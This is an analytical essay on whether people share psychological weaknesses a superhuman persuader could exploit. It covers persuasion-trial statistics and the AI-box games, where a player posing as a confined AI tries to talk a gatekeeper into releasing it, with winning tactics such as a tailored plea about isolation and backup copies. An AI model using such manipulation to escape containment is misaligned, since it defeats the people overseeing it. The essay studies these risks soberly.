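# Do human minds share weaknesses that a superhuman persuader could exploit in everyone?

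## What a shared exploit is, and how a trial could detect one

In recent years researchers have run large experiments in which a language model, such as ChatGPT, tries to change what people believe or do by conversing with them in text. Some writers on AI risk have an older and more speculative worry, that a sufficiently intelligent system could take over a human mind through text alone. They often cite the AI-box games, informal contests in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. If these writers are right about people in general, and not just about an unlucky few, then human minds share weaknesses, and a persuader who found them could use them on anyone.

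Whether human minds share such weaknesses depends on how alike people are. This is separate from whether AI persuades better than humans on average, because an AI could be more persuasive than any human and still not change most listeners' minds.

The persuadee is the person whose belief or choice the persuader is trying to change. An exploit, as the term is used here, is an input, or a method of choosing inputs, that moves the persuadee toward the persuader's goal whether or not the persuadee has good reason to move. A valid proof that persuades a mathematician is not an exploit, because an invalid proof would not persuade her once she had checked it. A trial in which the persuader argues only for true conclusions therefore can't show an exploit on its own, because good evidence alone might have persuaded people.

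Four possibilities need to be kept apart.

A fixed shared exploit is an unchanging input that works on nearly everyone. For example, a pickpocket's accomplice drops a tray of glasses in a café, and nearly everyone looks away from their bags. He doesn't need to know anything about the customers, and the same crash would work in another café. An input or method transfers when it works on a mind other than the one it was developed on, so a fixed shared exploit transfers by definition.

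An adaptive shared exploit is a single method that works on nearly everyone by adjusting its input to each person's responses. For example, a fortune-teller might offer vague guesses, watch the client's face and build on whichever guess gets a reaction. Each client hears different words, but if nearly all of them are convinced, they share a weakness to the method.

An individual exploit works on one particular person, and the persuader has to find a new one for each other person. For example, a daughter knows that her father will lend her the car if she first asks about his old motorbike. Her mother doesn't care about the motorbike, and the daughter can't use what she has learned about her father to work out what would persuade her mother.

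Minority susceptibility is a strong effect that occurs in only some people, whatever input the persuader chooses. For example, nearly everyone deletes a scam email offering a share of a dead prince's fortune, but a few people wire their savings, and no rewriting of the email would persuade the rest.

The borders between the four categories are not perfectly sharp. "Nearly everyone" is vague, and a method that moves 60% of people doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The line between individual and adaptive exploits depends on whether a single procedure could reliably find an individual exploit for any person. If it could, that procedure would itself be an adaptive shared exploit.

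### What a randomised trial measures

In a randomised persuasion trial, researchers randomly assign people to receive either the persuasion or a control, such as no conversation or a chat about something neutral, and then ask everyone the same question. Since only chance separates the groups, they should be alike in all other respects, so a difference between their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the persuasion. The average effect is the difference between the two groups' mean answers.

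*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) follows this pattern. UK adults rated their agreement with a political opinion before and after discussing it with a language model for two to ten turns. The effect was their mean rating after the conversation minus the mean rating of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Trials of this kind report effects in percentage points (pp), where one point is either one step on a 0–100 attitude scale or a difference of one between two percentages.

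Such a trial can't show the effect on any one person. That effect is the difference between the rating she would give after the persuasion and the rating she would give without it, and only one of the two can ever be observed. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a methods guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The trial can still estimate the average effect, because the control group stands in for what the treated group would have answered without the persuasion. But it can't recover heterogeneity, the variation between people in how much the same treatment moves them, which is what the four possibilities are about.

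### The same ten points, two ways

An average gain of 10 points on a 0–100 scale doesn't show how many people in a trial were persuaded. Every persuadee might have moved 10 points, or one in five might have moved 50 points while the others didn't move at all. The first result would be a mild fixed shared exploit, if the input was the same for everyone and didn't depend on good reasons. The second looks more like minority susceptibility. Because nobody can gain more than 100 points, an average gain of 10 guarantees only that at least one person in ten moved in the persuader's direction.

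A trial could then compare how spread out the answers are in each group, using the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of an answer from its group's mean. If the persuasion adds the same amount to everyone's answer, the mean shifts but the spread stays the same. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, a meta-analysis of drug trials, uses the same reasoning. If a drug has the same effect on every patient, the variance should be equal in the drug and placebo groups, and a wider spread in the drug group could come from patients responding differently.

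Let the control group have a standard deviation of 25. In the concentrated case the personal effects are 50 for a fifth of people and 0 for the rest, and those effects have a standard deviation of 20. If a person's effect has nothing to do with her starting attitude, the variances add:

25² + 20² = 1,025, and √1,025 ≈ 32.

In the even case, the treated group's spread stays at 25. A trial with a few hundred people in each group could fairly easily distinguish a spread of 32 from one of 25, so this approach looks promising.

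On a 0–100 scale, nobody who starts above 50 can gain 50 points, so the fifth of people who move that far must start in the lower half. If *r* is the correlation between a person's effect and the attitude they would hold without the persuasion, the treated variance is 25² + 20² + 2 × *r* × 25 × 20, where 25 is the standard deviation of attitudes without persuasion and 20 is that of the effects. At *r* = −0.4, the last term is −400, which cancels the 20² and leaves the treated standard deviation at 25. That correlation is plausible, since it arises whenever the fifth who move would otherwise average 20 points below the mean of the whole group. The average and the spread can therefore be the same whether everyone gains 10 points or a fifth of people gain 50 and the rest don't move.

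How much can the two spreads tell us, then? Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?*, give the limits. Write σ₁ for the treated standard deviation and σ₀ for the control one. Then

|σ₁ − σ₀| ≤ SD(effect) ≤ σ₁ + σ₀.

The rule comes from the variance of a difference, which is σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀. Here ρ is the correlation between the ratings each person would give with and without the persuasion. Nobody gives both ratings, so ρ can't be determined from such a trial, however much data it collects. Setting ρ to 1 gives the lower limit, and setting it to −1 gives the upper. With both spreads at 25, the standard deviation of the effects could be anything from 0 to 50. With spreads of 32 and 25, it lies between 7 and 57, so the effects in that trial must vary, but how much is still very uncertain.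 The limits can be somewhat tighter if the rating scale has a floor and a ceiling.

Galanter and colleagues had depression treatment in mind, where several research groups had argued that equal spreads in the drug and placebo groups leave little to gain from matching patients to treatments. That inference fails because, as the example shows, equal spreads are compatible with both identical effects and very different ones. Unequal spreads don't prove that effects differ, either. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* lists other things that can widen the spread of one group's answers, including selective dropout and quirks of the measuring instrument, and treats a difference in spread only as a screening test.

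Asking people for their opinion before the conversation as well as after it usually puts a tighter limit on how much the effects can vary between people. The same inequality applies to changes in rating, and changes usually vary much less than ratings do. Suppose the changes have a standard deviation of 8 in both the control group and the treated group. The effects can then have a standard deviation of at most 16, which rules out the concentrated case, because it needs 20. Many uneven cases remain possible. For example, if half the people move 20 points and half don't move, the standard deviation is only 10. Asking twice also doesn't reveal the effect on each person, because people in the control group change their answers too, out of inattention, second thoughts or noise.

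### When the answer is yes or no

Many outcomes have only two values, such as whether or not a person supports a policy. For these outcomes, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, sort people into four types. The already persuaded say yes with or without the message, and the never persuadable say no either way. The persuadable say yes only if they get the message, and contrarians say yes only if they don't get it.

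Say that support is 30% in the control group and 45% in the treated group. The 15-point gain is the share of persuadable people minus the share of contrarians. If there are no contrarians, the message moved 15% of people toward the view. But it might have driven away all of the 30% who would have supported the view without it, and then all 45% are converts. The share moved toward the view is therefore between 15% and 45%.

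The upper end of that range is far-fetched. Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021) reanalyses many randomised experiments on American political opinion and reports no case of backlash, meaning a message that moves one group toward its conclusion and another group away. That makes the low end of the range the better guess, though not a certain one. Coppock's evidence concerns group averages, so it would not reveal a handful of contrarians inside a group that moves toward the conclusion on average.

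Even so, the yes/no trial can rule out that the message won over nearly everyone, which the ten-point average could not. However much backlash there was, 55% of the treated group still withheld their support. The limits on the share of people moved also narrow when an effect is overwhelming. If support were 5% in the control group and 98% in the treated group, between 93% and 95% of people must have been moved toward the view. A trial can therefore detect a shared exploit that is strong enough to move almost everyone, but weak ones are hard to detect. The exploit would be fixed if everyone got the same text, but it could be fixed or adaptive if everyone had a live conversation.

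Economists often prefer the persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007 in a study of Fox News and Republican voting. It leaves out people who would have supported the view anyway, because a message can't persuade someone who already agrees. In the example, 70% of people would not have supported the view without the message, so the rate is 15/70, or about 21%. If there is backlash, this ratio is only a minimum, and the true rate could be as high as 45/70, or about 64%.

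The persuasion rate matters because a modest average can hide a nearly universal effect. If the same 15-point gain raises support from 80% to 95%, only 20% of people were available to be converted, and the message converted at least three-quarters of them, a persuasion rate of 75%. Jun and Lee note more generally that a small average may mean that few people were open to the message, or that the message was weak among those who were.

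Outside the laboratory there is a further complication, since not everyone who is offered a message takes it in. DellaVigna and Kaplan's formula allows for this by dividing by the difference in exposure as well:

*f* = (*y*T − *y*C) / (*e*T − *e*C) × 1 / (1 − *y*0),

where *y*T and *y*C are the shares saying yes in the treatment and control groups, *e*T and *e*C are the shares who actually received the message, and *y*0 is the share who would say yes without it. Researchers seldom know *y*0 and usually put *y*C in its place. Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, found that this commonly used measure does not in general estimate the persuasion rate of any population at all. The mismatch is easy to see once pointed out. Dividing by the exposure gap gives the effect on one group, the people who receive the message only because someone offered it to them. The other divisor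 counts the unconverted in the whole population, and these are different people.

Jun and Lee's example is an experiment that gave some households free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*. Among the 701 people in their data, about 35% of those offered the paper voted for the Democratic candidate for governor, against 30% of the control group. The offer raised regular newspaper reading by only about 6 percentage points. The usual formula gives a persuasion rate of 110%, which is impossible. Jun and Lee derive limits that put the true rate for the whole population between 7% and 63%. The simple ratio is correct when everyone assigned to the message receives it and nobody is persuaded in the opposite direction. Chat experiments come close to full exposure because participants have to hold the conversation, so the main concern there is backlash.

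### Who moved, and what a list of traits leaves out

Researchers who want to know more than the average effect usually look for moderators, which are measured traits, such as prior attitude or knowledge of the issue, that predict how large the effect is. They compute the average effect within each group and compare. Coppock and two colleagues had people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, then asked them and a control group for their view on a seven-point scale. Among online workers, the article moved Republicans by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Among policy professionals, it moved Republicans by 0.52 and Democrats by 0.29. The two parties started far apart, and both moved toward Paul's view. Coppock calls this pattern "persuasion in parallel", meaning that groups respond in the same direction and by roughly similar amounts, however much they disagree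 to begin with.

This is evidence that people are alike, and it counts against the idea that each political group needs its own message before it will move at all. But it is evidence about groups. If the one in five who moved 50 points in the concentrated case are spread evenly across parties, ages and levels of education, every group a researcher compares will show an average gain of 10 points. The moderator analysis will find no differences between groups, and persuasion will look perfectly parallel, even though four-fifths of the people in every group have not moved.

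Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016), in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, express this gap in a formula that splits each person's effect into a systematic part, which measured traits explain, and an idiosyncratic part, which they don't. A trial can estimate the systematic part. It can only set limits on the size of the idiosyncratic part, because that depends on the same unobservable correlation between each person's two possible answers. Machine-learning methods that search hundreds of traits at once make the systematic part larger and more accurate, but they also can't account for traits that nobody recorded.

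In AI persuasion trials, the usual traits explain little. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested 14 traits and found that two, prior attitude and issue knowledge, predicted how far AI outdid human persuaders. The result for prior attitude may partly be a ceiling effect, since people who already agree have less room to move up the scale. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion predicted the persuader's success only modestly, and expertise in the subject did not protect people. These results are equally consistent with people being much alike and with people differing a great deal in ways that the questionnaires miss.

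An apparent moderator may be a false positive. Even if a treatment affects everyone identically, twenty separate tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that, across four large replication projects, only one in five moderator findings replicated, compared with half of the ordinary average effects. Von Hippel and Schuetze (2025), in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, conclude that many reports of varying effects were false or overestimated. Even a moderator that replicates doesn't show that the trait causes the difference, as EGAP stresses, because the trial randomly assigns the treatment but not the trait. For example, if people who know little about an issue are persuaded more, teaching them about it might not make them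 harder to persuade.

### Testing the same person more than once

A more direct way to measure individual differences is to test the same person several times with the treatment and several times without it. Medicine does something similar in the n-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between two treatments in random order. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* explains that a collection of such trials lets researchers separate true differences in how patients respond from the other sources of variation that an ordinary trial mixes in with them. Niall Bolger, a psychologist at Columbia University, has argued for the same approach in experimental psychology, with statistical models that estimate both the average effect and its standard deviation across people. Repetition is essential because one treated answer and one untreated answer from the same person differ partly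 by noise, and only further pairs show whether that person is consistently easier to persuade than other people.

N-of-1 trials are hard to apply to persuasion. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, a review of experimental medicine, notes that these trials largely suit conditions with a stable baseline and effects that reverse when treatment stops, and that they have to manage carry-over from one period to the next. Researchers can wait for a blood-pressure drug to leave the body, but they can't return someone to her state before she heard and understood an argument, so they can't repeat the test on the same question from the same starting point.

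A trial can test the same person repeatedly by changing the issue each time. A participant might talk with the persuader about housing and immigration, and have neutral chats before being asked about taxes and schools, for comparison. Large trials already collect some of the data this requires. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, an average of between two and three each. Such data can show whether some people are persuadable on most issues, which bears on minority susceptibility, and whether one method works on most people across many issues, which bears on adaptive shared exploits. But two or three conversations reveal little about any one person, and the design can't show how a particular text affects a particular reader, because she reads each text only once.

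### Telling the persuader about the persuadee

Personalisation means giving the persuader facts about the person it is trying to persuade, such as age, politics or earlier answers, so that it can tailor its arguments. Researchers test it by randomly assigning whether the persuader gets these facts. If the informed persuader does better, then different people respond best to different inputs. This is a sign of individual exploits, or of an adaptive method that relies on such facts.

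A null result is harder to interpret. The persuader may have had the wrong facts, or not known how to use the right ones. Effects can also vary from person to person while the best choice remains the same for everyone, as Galanter and colleagues point out in the medical setting. If one argument beat all the others for every persuadee, moving some by 2 points and some by 40, knowing who was who would not help the persuader, because it would use that argument anyway. A personalisation arm tests whether the best input differs between people, so it can miss even very large differences in how far they move.

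In a live conversation, the persuader without the facts can learn many of them by asking. Both arms then contain an adaptive persuader, and the comparison measures only the advantage of having the facts from the start. To test whether adaptation matters, researchers would have to remove it, for instance by sending the message that persuaded one person, word for word, to several hundred strangers. A fixed shared exploit would persuade nearly all of them. If the message failed on most of them while the live persuader still succeeded with nearly everyone, the shared weakness would be to the method of adapting to each person, not to a particular message.

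## The AI-box games and the claim that text alone can take over a mind

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, published an imaginary dialogue about keeping a dangerous system under control. One speaker suggests sealing the AI in hardware whose only outside link is a text channel to its programmers, who would release it once they were convinced it was safe. The other replies that this might contain an AI less intelligent than people, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks both faster and better than a human, would persuade the programmers to release it, because "it can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal".

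The first speaker objects that he could always just say no. Yudkowsky had often heard this objection from real people, and he built a game to test it on them.

### How the game works

One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by then, the AI player normally loses and pays the gatekeeper an agreed sum, which was $10 in the first game. Play can continue past two hours if the gatekeeper is willing.

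Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after his second game. The AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything inside the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper must knowingly decide to let the AI out, so the AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by obtaining something a real AI could use to escape, such as an internet connection. Gatekeepers may resist by any means, including bad logic, dropping out of character and flat refusal, as long as they keep talking until time is up. A gatekeeper who answered "no" to everything for two hours would be certain to win.

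Other rules favour the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both must treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can say the week has passed. One commenter on Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account of a later game, pointed out that skipping time this way removes the most sensible defence against a clever argument, which is to go away, think it over and ask other people.

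Neither player may reveal what happened unless both agree. Yudkowsky made this rule because he expected anyone who read how a gatekeeper lost to reassure themselves that they wouldn't have fallen for it.

A human plays the AI in these games. If a person can sometimes persuade a determined gatekeeper to let the AI out, an AI more capable than any person could presumably do so more often. But a human player's loss is only weak evidence that such an AI would fail.

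### The record

Yudkowsky won both games he played in 2002. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. In 2008 he reported that he had played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Most of the later players came from LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. The most active was Tuxedage, who in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* described two wins against different opponents, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. For the game he played as the AI, he wrote stricter rules that forbade the gatekeeper to browse the web or to answer everything with a single letter. The table lists the games that players have reported in some detail.

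| AI player | Gatekeeper | When | Stake, where known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 | Released |
| Yudkowsky | Three others | By 2008 | Thousands of dollars | One released, two held out |
| Tuxedage | Leotal | By January 2013 | | Held out |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | 2013 | | Held out (the AI player conceded) |
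| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | 2013 | $40 | Released |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | 2013 | $750 | Held out |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | 2013 | $750 | Held out |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | By end of 2013 | | Released (one game or two) |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | 2015 | | Released |
| Ra | Datawitch | Later | None | Released |

The entry says "one game or two" because Tuxedage eventually reported a record of three wins and three losses without saying whether it included the game he won as gatekeeper. AI players therefore won either seven games out of thirteen or eight out of fourteen.

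The true success rate is almost certainly lower, because gatekeeper wins are unremarkable and few people write them up. At least two commenters on Datawitch's post mentioned in passing that they had once won as gatekeeper, and one of them wondered about publication bias for this reason. SoundLogic had won every game as gatekeeper before losing to Tuxedage. In 2013 Tuxedage thought that people had played a great many games, but he knew of hardly any AI players besides himself and Yudkowsky who had won.

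Yudkowsky's own five games are a cleaner sample, since he reported his losses along with his wins. Three wins in five is a success rate of 60%, but five games can't pin down a rate. The exact 95% interval takes in every underlying rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower limit is the rate at which three or more wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.15.

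Its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer wins would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) − *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.95.

At the bottom of this range, Yudkowsky's method works on about one gatekeeper in seven, which would look like minority susceptibility, and at the top it works on about nineteen in twenty, which would make it an adaptive shared exploit. The five games are compatible with both. The calculation also assumes that his gatekeepers were a random sample of some population, which they were not.

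He won both cheap games and only one of the three expensive ones. This is weak evidence that gatekeepers hold out when they have something to lose, because if three wins fell at random among five games, both cheap games would be wins three times in ten. Tuxedage won when SoundLogic had $40 at stake and lost twice when the gatekeeper had $750 at stake, which seems to fit the pattern. But he then announced that any future game would cost $3,000 to play and another $3,000 if he won, so his later win or wins may have been the most expensive of all.

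The gatekeeper who lost one of the higher-stakes games to Yudkowsky thought that money mattered. This person had meant to be indifferent to the stake, out of interest in the methods, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky has also called the higher-stakes games hard. But unlike the gatekeepers in the first two games, the people offering large sums seemed to him curious rather than sincerely convinced that an AI couldn't persuade them. Because the stake and the kind of gatekeeper changed together, nobody can separate their effects with three games.

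It also isn't obvious which stake is realistic. A person guarding a real AI would have far more at risk than $5,000, but he might come to believe that releasing it was right, and then he would have no reason to refuse. A gatekeeper in the game with $5,000 at stake has a reason to refuse even after the AI player has won the argument.

### What a release can show

Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who wanted to rely on boxing and said they couldn't imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them. Such confidence turned out to be a poor guide to resistance. Before their games, SoundLogic gave Tuxedage a 1% chance of winning, then raised it to 10% after hearing about the earlier games. Alexei gave Tuxedage 2%, the anonymous gatekeeper gave him less than 1%, and Tarwedge gave pinkgothic 0%. Two of these four released the AI. Alexei, who didn't, told Tuxedage afterwards that being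 unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable you are.

The gatekeepers may also have been easier to persuade than most people. They came largely from online communities that discuss AI risk at length and admire people who follow an argument wherever it leads. A commenter on Tuxedage's report suspected that the gatekeepers lost because they were too capable of taking arguments seriously, a problem less common in the general population. Another compared the game to getting a two-year-old who hates you to eat vegetables, where the child can still refuse even though the adult is much more intelligent.

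After their games, gatekeepers tended to swing to the opposite extreme. SoundLogic and the anonymous gatekeeper both put Tuxedage's chance against an average person at 90%, and Alexei put it at 80%. By then, Tuxedage had won one of his four games as the AI. With an 80% chance of winning each game, he would have done that badly only about 3% of the time. The estimates could still be right if volunteers are much harder to persuade than average people, but nobody has tested that. Tuxedage wondered whether his opponents were impressed partly because they had paid to play.

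Secrecy makes it hard to tell why a gatekeeper released the AI. The AI player might have exploited a mental weakness, or the gatekeeper might have given in out of boredom or in the hope that a famous defeat would make people take AI risk more seriously. Sceptics have also suggested secret bribes. For two of Tuxedage's games, someone who had played against him on another occasion read the log and confirmed that he had followed the rules. That check makes bribery unlikely, but the gatekeeper's motives remain uncertain.

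Pinkgothic's win as the AI is the one outsiders can examine most closely, because *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes most of the chat log. The AI mainly argued that keeping a thinking being in near-total isolation is cruel. It added that isolation would eventually damage its mind, and that its makers could hide the damage by restoring it from a backup. It then asked whether they had already done so, and begged Tarwedge, the gatekeeper, to tell it that it was the first copy. He released it after two hours and 32 minutes.

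The AI's plea seems to have exploited Tarwedge's compassion without giving him a good reason to release it. An AI's suffering is a reason to treat it differently, but it isn't evidence that the AI is safe to release, and the two players had agreed that its friendliness was unknown. However, they had also agreed that competent people had built the AI, and a LessWrong member who reviewed the game thought this might have made Tarwedge more trusting. He and pinkgothic were also regular roleplaying partners, and he had become absorbed in his part.

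Pinkgothic thought the plea would work on many people but not on everyone. Pure consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, would weigh the suffering of one AI against the danger to everyone else. One of the first readers to comment said he would never have done what Tarwedge did, which is the reaction Yudkowsky's secrecy rule was meant to prevent. But pinkgothic had aimed the plea at Tarwedge, not at that reader. A commenter on Tuxedage's report said that people who can defeat one tactic think they can defeat the person using it.

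Tuxedage chose his tactics to fit the person. Before playing SoundLogic, he researched his opponent's reasoning and personality, asked other people about him, and scripted 30 to 40 lines of attack, expecting to have time for seven or eight. He thought there might be a difficult trigger for controlling people, different for each opponent, which the AI player had to find. He didn't believe in an easy, universal one. His view is very close to the idea of an individual exploit. He blamed his loss to Alexei mainly on having misread Alexei's personality, and his loss to the anonymous gatekeeper partly on his own published advice, which had helped that person recognise what he was doing.

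All Yudkowsky has revealed about his method is that it involved no especially clever trick and that he "did it the hard way". If so, he had no fixed exploit that would work on everyone.

Datawitch is more inclined to believe that people share a weakness. When a reader asked whether the flaw that Ra had exploited was universal or at least common, Datawitch said yes, and expected the same technique to work faster a second time. But Datawitch lived with Ra and said that Ra knew them well, so this one loss can't show how well the technique would work on strangers.

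After thinking it over, SoundLogic no longer endorsed his decision to let the AI out, and said that Tuxedage had induced something like a phase in him. This is perhaps the best sign that some of these wins were exploits in the full sense, since a person who has heard a good argument usually still finds it good a week later. A temporary effect would be enough for an AI that needed only one lapse, but it falls well short of taking over a mind.

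None of these gatekeepers believed that they were releasing anything dangerous. One sceptic compared the game with prison, where inmates have every incentive to persuade their guards to release them but hardly ever succeed. Datawitch accepted that the stakes in the game are lower, but replied that the gatekeeper's task is also much easier than a real guard's, because it lasts two hours instead of a working life, the prisoner can't get out by any other route, and the prisoner isn't superintelligent. Datawitch concluded that human wins are at least weak evidence that a superintelligent AI could do the same. Yudkowsky described his own results as "strictly anecdotal evidence". They are good evidence against the claim that no words could ever change a resolute person's mind, because some of the gatekeepers had made that claim and then changed their minds. We can infer very little from the results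 about how many people could have held out.

### The argument from shared design

There is a separate evolutionary argument that human minds are built alike, so a believer in shared exploits doesn't have to rely on the games. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) make this argument most fully in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*.

A complex adaptation, such as the eye, has many parts that work only in combination, and it takes many genes to build. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes in every generation, so if the genes for an eye differed substantially from person to person, hardly any child would inherit a complete working set. Yudkowsky, who uses the same argument, gives the example of an adaptation that needs six genes, each present in 10% of the population. If they are inherited independently, the chance that one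 person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Natural selection can't favour a mechanism that almost never gets assembled, so complex mechanisms have to be close to universal in a species that reproduces sexually.

Tooby and Cosmides compare the mind with human anatomy. No two stomachs are exactly the same size or shape, but nearly everyone has one, in the same place and with the same connections. They expect mental mechanisms to share a common design and differ in degree in the same way. The main exception is that men and women have some different organs, but both sexes carry most of the genes for both designs, and a genetic switch selects between them.

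Some readers thought Yudkowsky's version went too far. He reasons that if gene B is useful only alongside gene A, then A must become almost universal before selection can favour B. One critic replied that B could spread while only a fifth of the population had A, provided B did no harm to people without A. Selection for B would still occur, but it would be five times weaker. Mechanisms can also fail. Perhaps 2% of people can't recognise faces, and many of them cope so well that nobody notices. These objections show that "universal" needs qualifying, but they don't overturn the general conclusion that people have most of their mental machinery in common.

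### From shared machinery to shared exploits

If people share the same mental machinery and it has flaws, they would seem to share those flaws too. Even so, it is doubtful that whatever works on one person will work on everyone.

If every front door on a street has the same model of lock, the key to number 12 still won't open number 14, because the pins inside are set to different heights. But because the locks share a design, a locksmith with a pick can open all of them by feeling how each pin responds. Similarly, shared human psychology is a much better argument that a persuader could exploit everyone by adapting to each person than that one fixed message would work on everyone.

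Tooby and Cosmides describe two ways in which people with the same mental mechanisms can come to differ. The first is inheritance. If everyone has a mechanism that regulates aggression, some people may still be born with a lower threshold for setting it off, which they call a "shorter fuse", so an insult that enrages one person would leave another calm. The second is experience. They distinguish a person's innate psychology, the machinery everyone shares, from the manifest psychology that results when this machinery has operated on one particular life. A persuader has to deal with the manifest kind. Everyone is born able to learn a language, for example, but a speech in Hungarian will stir only people who have learned Hungarian.

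We can't tell from the argument from design how widely the settings vary. If thresholds differ only a little between people, a sufficiently strong input could exceed nearly all of them, much as a sudden crash makes almost everyone look round. But an input strong enough for one person will put another on guard if the thresholds differ a great deal.

Tooby and Cosmides also discuss a real case of shared exploits, though it involves parasites rather than persuaders. Disease-causing parasites breed so quickly that they can adapt to a host's body within its lifetime. Parasites that have got past one host's defences have also got past those of every genetically identical host. Tooby and Cosmides argue that this is why long-lived animals reproduce sexually, since mixing genes gives each child a body that its parents' parasites haven't met. They picture three houses with the same layout, built of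 wood, brick and stone. The houses are identical for the people who live in them, but termites that eat the wooden one can't eat the brick one.

A persuader is more like the occupant than the termite, because it works on what people notice, want and fear, which belong to the layout. Differences in body chemistry would therefore be no protection, and the comparison seems to favour the believers. But people have long tried to manipulate each other. If a sentence could make nearly anyone hand over their food, someone would probably have found it, and selection would have favoured those who could resist it. This gives some reason to expect that no simple, powerful and fixed exploit remains within reach of ordinary human trial and error, but much less reason to rule out exploits that no human could have found.

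### How much can text do?

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe couldn't construct ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. Most people would probably be just as confident about themselves.

A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ strings of ten words, and Caplan, like the gatekeepers who couldn't imagine losing, has read almost none of them. Yudkowsky's reply to people like them is that when someone can't think of an argument that would convince them, their brain has searched for one and not yet found it, which doesn't mean that none exists.

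Caplan has a better reason for confidence than his lack of imagination, though. To make a contented man kill himself, ten words would have to work against nearly everything he wants, and nobody has shown that any short text can do that. Ten words can have a very large effect when they appeal to something the reader already wants. For example, "Your daughter has been hurt. Come to the hospital now" would get almost any parent of a daughter out of a meeting, if they trusted the sender.

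He is also denying much less than Yudkowsky asserted. Tuxedage's game with Alexei ran to about 13,000 words and the next one to 17,000, and in each the AI player could respond to what the gatekeeper had just typed. In a later discussion, Yudkowsky gave himself a decent chance with only a single sentence, even against a gatekeeper who had promised to destroy the AI at once, provided that the gatekeeper believed in boxing and the stakes were huge. Another participant doubted that superintelligence would help enough in so short a message, and pointed out that there must be some limit, since even the best possible one-character message would persuade nobody. Others thought that a really good opening line might make the gatekeeper curious enough to keep reading, in which case the ten words would not have to persuade the gatekeeper on their own.

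Sceptics have a more general argument about channels. A chess program far stronger than any human could lose to a mediocre player if it had to start with half its pieces. An AI behind a text terminal is short of pieces too. It can't offer companionship in person, or a ride in a fast car, and it sees nothing of its listener except typed words. How much this matters depends on what the AI is trying to do, and one LessWrong contributor has sorted the possibilities into five levels:

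1. The AI persuades less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesman.
2. It persuades about as well as an ordinary person who really wants something.
3. It matches history's most charismatic leaders, and can give people goals they would never otherwise have had.
4. It goes beyond any human, either by acting as a personal charismatic leader to everyone at once or by getting people to do things they would never normally do, as hypnotists are supposed to.
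5. It can make a listener do anything the body is capable of, perhaps with a burst of noise.

The contributor would be surprised if persuasion could go beyond the fourth level, that of a personal charismatic leader. AI has already passed the second level in at least one respect, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that it out-persuades expert humans on political questions. Taking over a mind sounds like the fifth level. Winning the AI-box game requires only that the other player make one voluntary decision inside a story, and people who are not among history's most charismatic leaders have won it. The games therefore do not directly support the most alarming version of the claim.

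Even on the third level, influence may depend on finding the right people. Rasputin had great power over the Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, who believed he could heal their son. Others at court were unmoved, and some of them murdered him. The same contributor doubts that people differ enough for an AI to gain much from using more than about a hundred psychological profiles. If that guess is right, people are more alike than the idea of individual exploits implies. A persuader would need only about a hundred approaches and a way to tell which one to use, which together would form an adaptive shared exploit.

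The fifth level faces a further difficulty, which the contributor explains with two computers. Both show the same picture and accept the same keystrokes, but one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack written for one will generally fail on the other, and an outsider looking at the screens can't see which instructions the processors are carrying out. Two people who give the same answers may likewise produce them in quite different ways. An attacker who can't see how is limited to crude methods that don't depend on the details, such as offering someone a million pounds.

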